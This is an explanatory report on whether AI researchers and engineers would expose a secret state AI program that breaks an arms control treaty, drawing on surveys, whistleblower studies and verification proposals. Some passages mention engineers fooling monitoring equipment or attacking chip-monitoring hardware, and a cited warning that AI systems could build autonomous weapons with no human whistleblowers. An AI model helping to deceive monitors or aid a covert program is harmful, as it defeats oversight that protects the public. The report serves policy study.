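# AI workers' attitudes to national security work, dissent and disclosure

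## What AI workers can do when they object, and why it matters for secret programs

AI workers are the researchers, engineers and other technical staff who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work for defense contractors, universities or governments. Since 2018, some have petitioned against military contracts, resigned over safety and campaigned for a right to warn the public about dangers they see at work. Their record is relevant to whether an insider would reveal a secret state AI program that broke an international arms control agreement.

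No known survey of AI workers covers that question, and no known case has tested it. The available evidence instead covers what AI workers say about defense work, which contracts they have protested, why they have quit and what they have told outsiders. Most of it comes from private companies, where the worst penalty is usually a lost job or a lawsuit. Conclusions about a secret national program, meaning an AI project that a state runs or directs and hides from the public or from its treaty partners, are therefore inferences from a different kind of workplace.

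### Why AI agreements depend on insiders

Treaties that would halt or limit advanced AI exist only as proposals, and much of the work on them concerns verification, or how each party could check that the others comply. Data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, writes Scher (2026) in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, and the research itself may need few chips. Scher cites an analysis which found that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Proving an idea at full scale takes far more hardware and is easier to detect.

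Satellites can miss even a large data center, because a state could build it underwater, underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Counting chips shows how much computing power a state owns, but not what the state ran on it.

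According to Baker and colleagues, the people who would know about a hidden data center include the AI engineers, the officials who ordered the project, the construction, maintenance and security crews, the suppliers of chips and energy, and the finance and legal staff. Fewer people would know if a state lied about the work done in a data center that inspectors already know of. They would mainly be the researchers on the project, the officials behind the lie and the engineers who fool the monitoring equipment. Published credits give a sense of how many people work on a large AI model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini.

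This is why Scher's informal cost-benefit ranking of eight mechanisms against covert projects puts whistleblowers first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year, with asylum for those who come forward and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues describe one such channel, in which employees would take turns visiting an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had talked.

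Whether anyone would talk is much less certain. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these programs unclear, since it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and a determined state could confine the work to a small group it had vetted and monitored. Automation may shrink the group further. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect, though Baker and colleagues think some people would remain as leaders, overseers and data-center staff. The state can largely decide how many accomplices to use but has less control over their loyalty, on which the record of AI workers offers some evidence.

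### From silence to disclosure

The economist Albert O. Hirschman supplied the usual terms for workers' options when they object in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organization, such as a firm or a state, can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyal members put off leaving and are more inclined to complain first. Leaders can infer from a departure that something is wrong, but members who complain can explain what the problem is.

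An AI worker who objects to a project has several options, which range roughly from the safest to the most dangerous. They include dissent, which is any open objection to a decision by an employer or government, and disclosure, which is passing non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the organization.

| Response | In Hirschman's terms | Usual cost to the worker | What outsiders learn |
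|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Loyalty, or plain acquiescence | None at work | Nothing |
| Avoid the project | Partial exit | A less interesting post, some standing | Nothing |
| Complain internally | Voice | A manager's goodwill, perhaps a promotion | Nothing, unless the complaint leaks |
| Sign a petition | Voice | Little in a crowd, more for organizers | How many staff object, usually to something already public |
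| Strike | Voice, with a threat of exit | Pay, possibly the job | How strongly staff object |
| Resign quietly | Exit | Salary, shares, access | That someone left |
| Resign publicly | Exit and voice | The same, plus some future employers | An opinion, with reasons in general terms |
| Make an authorized disclosure | Voice, through a channel the law provides | Retaliation, even where the law forbids it | Facts, but only for a few officials |
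| Make an unauthorized disclosure | Voice, in breach of a contract or secrecy law | A lawsuit, or prison if the facts are state secrets | Facts, for the press, the public or a foreign body |

Workers don't have to try these options in order, and a later one isn't always harder than an earlier one. A well-paid researcher with offers from three rivals may find it easier to resign publicly than to have a long quarrel with a manager, unless the researcher has signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticize the company. Quitting also limits what a worker can disclose later, since a former employee's inside knowledge stops on the last day of work.

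Hirschman used the example of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War to discuss how voice, his term for objecting from within, fails inside a government. Many stayed because they believed they could do more good from within. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, treated them as the resident doubters and discounted what they said. An AI worker who stays on a troubling project to moderate it runs the same risk, and outsiders cannot tell that worker from a contented one.

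Most public dissent by AI workers reveals their opinions rather than secrets. The Google employees who petitioned in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, mainly made their objections public. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a more recent case in which, after a backlash from OpenAI staff, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. Press coverage reportedly fed the backlash, so some of the information behind it came from outside the company. The backlash succeeded as a protest, but it required no one to reveal a model, a contract or a hidden project, so it is weak evidence about whether the same people would do so.

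Even quiet responses can leave signs that outsiders notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Scher lists hiring among the things intelligence agencies could watch for signs of forbidden AI research. If a group of prominent researchers all stopped publishing, that might raise similar suspicion, though it would be much weaker evidence than an insider's account.

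### Classification, clearance and need to know

A government classifies information when it decides that releasing it would damage national security, and the law then restricts who may see it. The United States uses three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage officials expect a leak to cause. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a given level. To see particular information at that level, the person must also have a need to know, meaning that their duties require it.

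Need-to-know rules limit what any one insider could disclose. An engineer might speed up a training run without learning what the model is for, and a procurement officer might buy chips without learning where they go. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could show employees the state's official declarations about their work and ask whether these match what they have seen. An employee who had never heard of a violation might still notice a false number. They concede that enough compartmentalization and loyalty might defeat the method.

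Secrecy also removes the middle steps of the ladder. Staff cannot openly petition against a program whose existence is classified, because the petition would itself be an unauthorized disclosure. A strike has the same problem, and a public resignation has to be vague. Staff can still stay silent, avoid the work, complain internally, leave quietly or use one of the two forms of disclosure, but they lose most of the steps on which AI workers have the longest public record.

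In the United States, the authorized channels for raising concerns about classified work include inspectors general, who are watchdogs within federal agencies, and the intelligence committees of Congress. An American who gave classified information to a foreign or international inspector would be making an unauthorized disclosure, even if the program broke a treaty that the United States had signed, unless the treaty and domestic law already allowed such reports.

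### Loyalty to whom

An AI worker on a state project may feel loyal to colleagues, an employer, a country and humanity, and these loyalties can conflict. A disclosure that the worker believes will protect the public may also put teammates under investigation, lose the employer a contract and give a rival state an advantage.

Patriotism and concern for safety can each lead a worker either to disclose a secret program or to keep quiet about it. Someone who fears that the program will produce a system nobody can control has a patriotic reason to stop it, because their own country would suffer too. A colleague with the same fear might keep quiet, reasoning that exposure would end the program at home while a less careful rival carried on. The two disagree about what the rival is doing, and on a classified project the state has a good deal of influence over what workers believe about that.

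*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty on which Scher's paper builds, argues for whistleblowers partly on the grounds that people involved in a secret violation may themselves worry about the danger. According to its notes, states could pay for genuine reports, but this might look like paying citizens to defect from their own countries. Scher is more willing to use rewards and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, those whistleblowers report financial misconduct, and few of them have to wonder whether they are betraying their country.

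Scher also proposes that national leaders publicly declare it a serious offense to join a covert AI program, even on a superior's orders, and encourage people to report such programs. The aim is to make disclosure patriotic. There is a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration is worth less if the leaders who make it are also running the program.

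Loyalty also affects whom a worker tells. A worker who trusts the country's institutions would probably go to an inspector general or a congressional committee before a foreign inspector. That could end the violation without the treaty partners ever learning of it.

### The federal role in frontier AI in late 2026

The US government and the frontier labs have drawn much closer during 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, and links the change to models that quickly find cybersecurity flaws. That month the Department of Defense (DOD), which the government also calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In July a voluntary scheme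 for reviewing models before release was near completion, though Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) noted doubts about whether it was really voluntary.

In September six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The White House then set up the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI and the government's dealings with the companies. The name follows an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The task force's leaders report directly to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to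 Coordinate US AI Policy*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair, and the vice chairs are Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at DOD, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office.

The SI Force has 120 days from its announcement on October 4 to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's responsibility for them (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Hashim and Irwin reported that at its first meeting it commissioned a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned Michael to set up ways to report incidents. In early December it gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer. They also describe government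 approval before a model's release as, in effect, the administration's current approach, although no statute requires it.

The auditor deadline is one of five commitments with dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each also pledged to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, each pledged to have minimum standards for those controls in place and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

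The SI Force is a public body, and nothing in these reports suggests a secret national program. Because of who leads it, senior intelligence and defense officials now deal directly with the companies that employ many AI workers. The new safety teams, auditors and board committees could give a worried employee more people to complain to about a company's own models, but none of the five commitments covers a program the government itself runs.

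## Three answers to whether AI workers would expose a secret program

There are three main answers to whether AI workers would expose a secret program. On the conscience view, AI workers who have risked money and careers to warn the public about a company would also do so to warn about a state, and one such person is enough to expose a program. On the loyalty view, those who join a secret program will keep its secrets, since most AI workers accept defense work and a foreign threat makes them more willing to do it. On the circumstances view, attitudes matter less than whom the program recruits, what each person knows, which channels exist for raising concerns and how severe the penalty for disclosure is.

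Most people who write about insiders and AI agreements think disclosure depends on both conscience and circumstances. They expect some insiders to be willing to talk, and look for ways to make talking safer.

### Conscience carries over

The conscience view starts from what AI workers have already done. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing his equity rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has documented six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from frontier AI companies and large technology firms. One of the six sent US regulators safety reports that contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. Worry about safety also extends beyond the few who go public. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report that found significant concern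 about safety among workers at some of the leading companies.

All of this concerns companies, but people who hold the conscience view can argue that a secret state program would give the same workers a stronger motive. Someone who believes that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity has no reason to fear it less when a government builds it, and outsiders would have less chance of stopping it. If there were a treaty, the state would also be breaking its own promise about a danger that its leaders had publicly acknowledged, and workers would find that harder to justify to themselves than an ordinary defense contract.

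Some evidence from outside AI suggests that government employees can act on conscience too. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and coded each one from interviews, press reports and academic work. Thirteen involved governments and six involved intelligence, including three at the National Security Agency (NSA). At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, usually alongside others, while eight had a financial one. At least 17 suffered retaliation. The sample includes Chelsea Manning, who was imprisoned for giving US military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who was imprisoned for leaking an NSA report to The Intercept.

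However, everyone in the sample had spoken up. Lists of famous whistleblowers leave out the people who knew the same things and kept quiet, so the study can describe those who disclose but cannot estimate how many insiders would. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and collected what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but found it too sparse to publish as data. Their findings about motives are better supported, because a separate study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found that integrity, justice and altruism were the top three, even though those whistleblowers stood to receive 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered.

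The conscience view can be right even if we don't know the exact share of insiders willing to expose a program, provided that enough people share the secret. Baker and colleagues base their case for what they call personnel-based verification on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without a leak. If a program needs hundreds of people, the secret may get out even if nearly all of them are loyal.

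### How verification proposals would use insiders

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether states sign an AI agreement at all can depend on whether they can check each other's compliance. Technical checks may leave a sizable gap, which insiders could help to fill. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China prepared for a year before a deal with the United States, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate appears in a passage quoted in the discussion of the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, and the group says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

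*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers, including employees, contractors and local residents, among ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and training runs. It mostly proposes incentives, such as payment for verified information, anonymous channels, legal support and job protection. It cites as a precedent three people who revealed in 2016 that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' money. The bank paid a $415 million settlement, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. That case depended on an independent regulator willing to pay for information, and a state hiding its own program would have no such regulator at home.

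Wasil and colleagues also concede that incentives may not be enough, because a determined state could physically or digitally block employees from reaching the verifiers. They propose regular face-to-face interviews with staff. They class whistleblowing as a method that a country can use without the suspect state's permission, but interviews inside an AI developer require that state to grant access. Interviews are therefore most useful at sites the state has already declared and least useful for a site that nobody outside knows about.

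Interviews have an advantage over waiting for volunteers because they can work on people who don't want to disclose anything. Baker and colleagues treat them as a separate layer of verification for this reason. A group that has agreed to lie must keep its story consistent under questioning, and some of its members may lie badly. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes holding such interviews at neutral sites. Better lie detection would make the interviews more informative, and Scher lists research on it as an option. The CIA and NSA already require polygraph tests of all their personnel, though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detection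 because governments could abuse it.

Other proposals are meant to reduce what a worker has to give away. Baker and colleagues propose that employees check the state's declarations, which they could do on a single computer. One representative of the state and one of the inspectors would sit in the room, neither able to see the screen, and the employee would hand over no code or data. Scher suggests that declared AI developers could periodically submit statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no banned research is under way or planned. Both ideas would be easier on a worker's conscience than leaking a document, and a loyal engineer who would never contact a foreign official might still refuse to sign a false statement.

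Several drafts also promise protection. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, part of a draft treaty, would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, including imprisonment and visa cancellation, and void any non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement that purported to limit a protected report. It would also make mistreating a whistleblower a treaty violation in its own right. Asylum abroad is less certain. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* say that states may need a supplementary agreement before AI whistleblowing counts as grounds for it. Promises of protection at home have a more basic problem, because they come from the same government that would be breaking the treaty.

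Intelligence agencies could also recruit insiders, with or without a treaty. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, defines espionage as officers collecting secret information from foreign agents. By that definition, an AI worker who told a rival's intelligence service about a secret program would be taking part in espionage, even if the motive was public-spirited. Many people who would warn the press about an employer would refuse to do that.

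### Acceptance and loyalty prevail

The case that AI workers would not expose a secret program rests on evidence about their attitudes to defense work, rather than on a named author's argument about disclosure. Surveys suggest that most AI workers do not object to such work in general and that a foreign threat makes them more willing to do it. The surveys do not cover disclosure, so it is an inference that workers who accept a project would also keep its secrets.

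The inference is reasonable for people who have chosen to join. A worker who accepts a post in a secret program has already agreed to serve the state and has probably heard why the work is necessary. If officials add that a rival is also cheating on the treaty, the worker may stay silent out of conscience. On this view, public protests at technology companies are a poor guide because they mainly reflect the views of objectors, many of whom would turn down a secret program or never receive an offer.

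The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows how strong this loyalty can be. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left its Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb effort. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. Even he kept the secret, and let colleagues believe he had left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

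The same project also shows a weakness in the loyalty view. Two other physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Both had communist sympathies, and Hall later said he had acted partly because of the prospect of an American monopoly on the bomb. Almost everyone at Los Alamos was loyal, but the most important rival still found out about the bomb. Under an AI treaty, the rival is the party that would need to learn of a secret program. However, neither physicist was reporting a broken agreement, and political sympathy for a rival state is a different motive from fear of a technology.

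Beri and Baker's cases support the loyalty view less than one might expect. Two of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have hesitated because of the harm to their organization, and 25 did not. But the sample distorts this figure most, because people who put the organization first would have stayed silent and never made the list. Pressure from other people was more common. At least 14 stood to lose social standing by speaking, for example in a workplace that strongly discouraged it. A small team that lives and works together behind a fence could exert much more of that pressure than an office in San Francisco.

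### Circumstances decide

People who draft whistleblower laws and people who design security rules want opposite things from an insider, but both expect the same person to behave differently if conditions change. Neither group needs to believe that AI workers are unusually brave or patriotic.

Recruitment determines whose attitudes matter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI companies employ security officers with expertise in clearances and personnel security, and cites proposed defense legislation as a model for insider-threat rules at DOD contractors. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) likewise treats personnel security and counterintelligence as major parts of a national effort to build AI smarter than people. These measures are aimed mainly at spies, but vetting could also remove some candidates with a history of public dissent. A clearance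 also normally requires US citizenship, which would exclude many people who work at frontier labs today.

Scher informally guesses that if a treaty made frontier AI research illegal, the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This would further narrow the pool of researchers, and those still willing to do the work would presumably be less troubled by the danger than those who had stopped. Scher also suggests sting operations in which fake recruiters look for researchers willing to join a covert project. These might be useful even if they caught few people, because real recruiters would then have trouble persuading strangers and would have to rely on people already known to be loyal. That would slow the project down but also leave it with fewer potential whistleblowers.

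What each person knows matters at least as much. At least 27 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported. Need-to-know rules would keep most staff of a secret program from learning that much. Some specialists would be hard to hide, however. Defeating the hardware that inspectors use to monitor chips would take experts in attacking hardware, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good work in that field and that they know each other. Inspectors could identify most such people and give them a chance to talk.

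Automation could make these questions less important by replacing the workers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could rapidly develop autonomous weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle. As a possible countermeasure, Baker and colleagues mention requiring automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A state could remove or omit the training for this behavior, but whoever did so would know about the violation.

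Reporting channels matter because most people do not go to a journalist first. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported to someone inside the organization, but at least 83 percent eventually reported to someone outside it. At least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on the report. That doubt is reasonable when internal reports go back to the people responsible. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team. LawAI supports a proposed federal law that would forbid retaliation against employees who lawfully disclose important information about wrongdoing to the government. That would help a worker whose company was hiding something, but in a secret national program the government itself would be hiding it, so the worker would need to report to a part of government that was not involved, such as a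 congressional committee.

A project's designers can also decide how many people work outside its strictest security rules. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a team working on verification technology could operate outside the core project with less strict clearances, perhaps at a national laboratory. Staff on that team could work with foreign counterparts more easily. They would also know less about the project itself, so they might have nothing to reveal through those contacts.

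The penalties for disclosure also differ between companies and classified programs. Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff can lose their jobs at any time, along with future payouts that may be very large. Employers can also retaliate against employees who are not US citizens, a large share of the AI workforce, by withdrawing sponsorship of their visas. Courts cannot always stop this in time, even where the retaliation is illegal, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026). In a classified program, the main threat is prison. If people respond to penalties at all, moving workers from a company to such a program should reduce disclosure, even if nobody's opinions change.

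Experiments give the circumstances view some support. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, although the evidence conflicts on whether money weakens moral motives. But the view can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, because its supporters can attribute any disclosure to a good channel and any silence to a harsh penalty. For the view to be useful, they need to specify in advance which conditions matter and by how much. They also need to explain why people like Manning and Winner leaked despite severe penalties.

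### Where the three answers part

The disagreement comes down to four questions. Each has possible evidence that would favor one answer over the others.

| Question | Would favor conscience | Would favor loyalty | Would favor circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widespread is objection? | Many object, including people already on defense projects | Few object, and fewer still under a foreign threat | Objection varies sharply with the task, the customer and the method of hiring |
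| Do objectors release secrets or only opinions? | Objectors repeatedly reveal internal facts at a high personal cost | Objectors petition or resign but keep secrets | Similar workers reveal more where a safe channel exists |
| Does behavior toward an employer predict behavior toward a state? | Government insiders disclose about as often as company insiders who know of similar wrongdoing | People who criticized companies fall silent once they serve the state | Most of the difference disappears where penalties and channels are alike |
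| How many willing people are needed? | One credible report is enough to start an inspection | Colleagues deny a lone report and officials dismiss it | The number depends on who knows enough to give a report that others can check |

Surveys are most useful for showing how widespread objection is, but a majority in favor of defense work would be only limited evidence against the conscience view. That view requires only that a small minority object and that some of them work inside the program. The loyalty view is correct only if recruiters can keep nearly all of these objectors out, or if working in the program changes their minds. A survey of the whole profession cannot show whether either is true. Surveys also record only what people say they would do, often about ordinary defense work, and a respondent may accept that work but reject a program that breaks a treaty.

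Whether a protest reveals secrets or expresses opinions matters more than its size, though some cases fall in between. For example, the terms of a company's exit agreements are confidential and embarrassing, but revealing them does not expose the company's technology and carries much less legal risk than revealing a state secret.

The comparison between employers and states is the hardest to make. Beri and Baker's sample contains 13 government cases and 16 from for-profit companies, which shows that people disclose in both settings. Comparing how readily they disclose would require knowing how many people in each setting learned of serious wrongdoing and said nothing. Any list of cases also omits classified programs that never leaked, which makes government insiders look more likely to disclose than they are. Such lists also omit authorized disclosures that stayed confidential, which has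 the opposite effect.

One willing person may be enough to reveal a program, but not always enough to stop it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, so a true report can arrive among thousands of useless ones. Someone must then decide to act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. A report may also come too late. At least two thirds of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but where it was ongoing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, and a secret AI program might finish its work in less time than that.

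## What surveys of AI workers say about defense work

The best figures on how AI workers regard defense work come from three surveys conducted between 2019 and 2021. They suggest that most AI workers accept at least some military work, a minority dislike the idea, and many more object when a machine could kill without a human's approval. This is milder than the rift between the technology industry and DOD that many commentators described after the 2018 protest at Google over Project Maven. The surveys can show how common objection is but not how often it would lead to disclosure.

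### Who took part

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the survey that comes closest to asking AI workers about their own conduct (Aiken, Kagan and Page 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who worked at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas and listed a skill such as machine learning or computer vision. They emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and received 160 replies. Of the respondents, 62 percent worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, and 81 percent of those who gave their citizenship were Americans. Many skipped questions or took a shorter version of the survey, so some results come from only about 70 people.

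The research institute RAND published a larger survey in its 2022 report *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use of AI* (Edwards, 2022). Some worked at three large Silicon Valley companies, some worked for defense contractors, and others were graduates of leading computer science departments. Two Pentagon offices paid for the research. The U.S. Department of Defense's application for permission to run it, *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*, cites the Google protest and a worry that such objections could cut the military off from the best engineers. The department had planned for 4,000 responses.

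Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a more academic and international group. They wrote to 3,030 researchers who had papers at one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the questionnaire in September and October 2019. About 80 percent worked in academia, including some who also had a job in industry, and just over half worked in North America.

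| | Aiken and colleagues | RAND | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Staff with AI skills at AI companies in six US metropolitan areas | Engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defense contractors, and computer science graduates | Machine learning researchers in many countries |
| Dates | March to May 2020 | December 2020 to April 2021 | September to October 2019 |
| Replies | 160 | 1,178 | 524 |
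| Response rate | 4% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Main question on defense | Would you work on this project? | Are you comfortable with the military using AI this way? | Do you support other researchers working on this? |

The three main questions measure different attitudes. An engineer can be comfortable with the army using AI to plan its supply routes but not want to do that work, and a researcher can refuse weapons work without objecting to a colleague who accepts it. None of the surveys was designed to sample frontier labs specifically, and those labs employed far fewer people when the surveys were run than they do now.

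### General attitudes to the military

Aiken and colleagues asked people how they felt about working on an AI project with DOD funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent were negative (figures are rounded). Few felt strongly either way, and more were extremely positive than extremely negative. These results are consistent with a 2019 poll of technology workers that Aiken and colleagues cite, in which 59 percent thought technology companies should work with the US government on military projects, though little is known about how the pollsters chose their sample.

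When respondents gave reasons in their own words, about 65 percent said the best reason to take DOD work was the chance to do good, most often for the country, and 40 percent mentioned research opportunities or funding. The most common reason against it was the risk of doing harm, which 59 percent gave. When respondents chose from a list instead, the top benefit was interesting problems and the top drawback was discomfort with how DOD might use the work.

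People who had worked for an employer with DOD contracts were more positive about defense work than those who had not, especially if they had worked on the contracts themselves. So were people who knew more about DOD's AI projects and people who trusted the government. Experience with defense work may reassure people, or people who dislike the idea may avoid such employers from the start. A single survey is not enough to show which explanation is right, but either would make a secret program's staff more favorable to defense work than the profession as a whole. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the East and West Coasts or between larger and smaller companies.

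The neutral group is the hardest to interpret. Someone with no strong feelings about a DOD grant might join a secret program for the salary or the research and never think about disclosure, or they might object if they learned that the program broke a treaty.

Nearly 90 percent of RAND's respondents considered military force justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression, according to an English summary of the findings in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, from the Argentine defense university UNDEF. Silicon Valley engineers held such views with little personal connection to the armed forces; fewer than 2 percent had served, compared with almost 20 percent of the engineers at defense contractors.

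### Objections depend on the use

Attitudes change a good deal when the question names a particular project. In an experiment by Aiken and colleagues, each person read about one of five imaginary DOD contracts their employer was considering bidding for. One contract would use machine learning to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, and another would do the same for global relief with US allies. Two would give soldiers augmented-reality headsets to make them more effective in battle, in a US version and a version with allies. The last would improve DOD's back-office operations.

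Of the 21 people who read about US disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on the project, as were 81 percent of the 26 who read about global relief. Only 42 percent of the 19 who read about the US battlefield project were willing. Across all five contracts, 64 percent were willing, including 41 percent who were very willing. Working with allies made no significant difference. People were also less willing to work on the back-office project than on disaster relief, so distance from combat cannot fully explain the differences. Many apparently wanted the work to be beneficial as well as harmless.

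RAND's respondents made similar distinctions. According to CSET's later comparison of the two surveys, they were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective and non-battlefield uses, including auditing payments, helping after natural disasters, managing battlefield supply chains and using force to intercept unmanned weapons. About a third of the engineers at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, and 71 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. Respondents were less concerned when a human made the final decision, but many still worried about systems that only recommended lethal force.

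Zhang and colleagues found the strongest opposition, partly because they asked about the most controversial technology, lethal autonomous weapons. They defined these as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Of the researchers who answered, 58 percent strongly opposed others in their country working on such weapons for its military. Only 20 percent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics, which the researchers slightly favored on average. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, and 9 percent opposed it.

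The general public makes the same exception. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, but people did not object to military AI as such. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some of these people may see military AI as strategically necessary. Nobody has tested whether AI workers reason the same way. If they do, a worker's fear of advanced AI would not by itself indicate opposition to a national program.

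These results fit the circumstances view better than either of its rivals, since the same people accept one project and reject another. They are harder to apply to a secret program that trains a general-purpose AI system, because such a system has no single use and managers could describe it to staff as a defense against cyberattacks or a tool for medical research. Respondents' objections were linked to visible purposes, above all killing and surveillance, and the surveys included no questions about the danger of losing control of a very capable system. Zhang and colleagues did find that 68 percent of researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but their definition of safety included ordinary reliability, and agreement is weak evidence that someone would defy a government.

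### What respondents said they would do

Aiken and colleagues asked people what they would do if their employer bid for the contract they had just read about. Across all five contracts, 36 percent said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 percent said they would do nothing, and 20 percent said they would avoid working on it. Some said they would take their concerns to a superior. People were least likely to choose public protest, resigning or threatening to resign, and speaking out publicly.

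People who read about a battlefield contract most often chose to avoid the project, and the typical objector among them would have done so without telling anyone outside the company. Most of the actions chosen by people in the battlefield and back-office groups opposed the bid, though the questionnaire offered more ways to oppose it than to support it.

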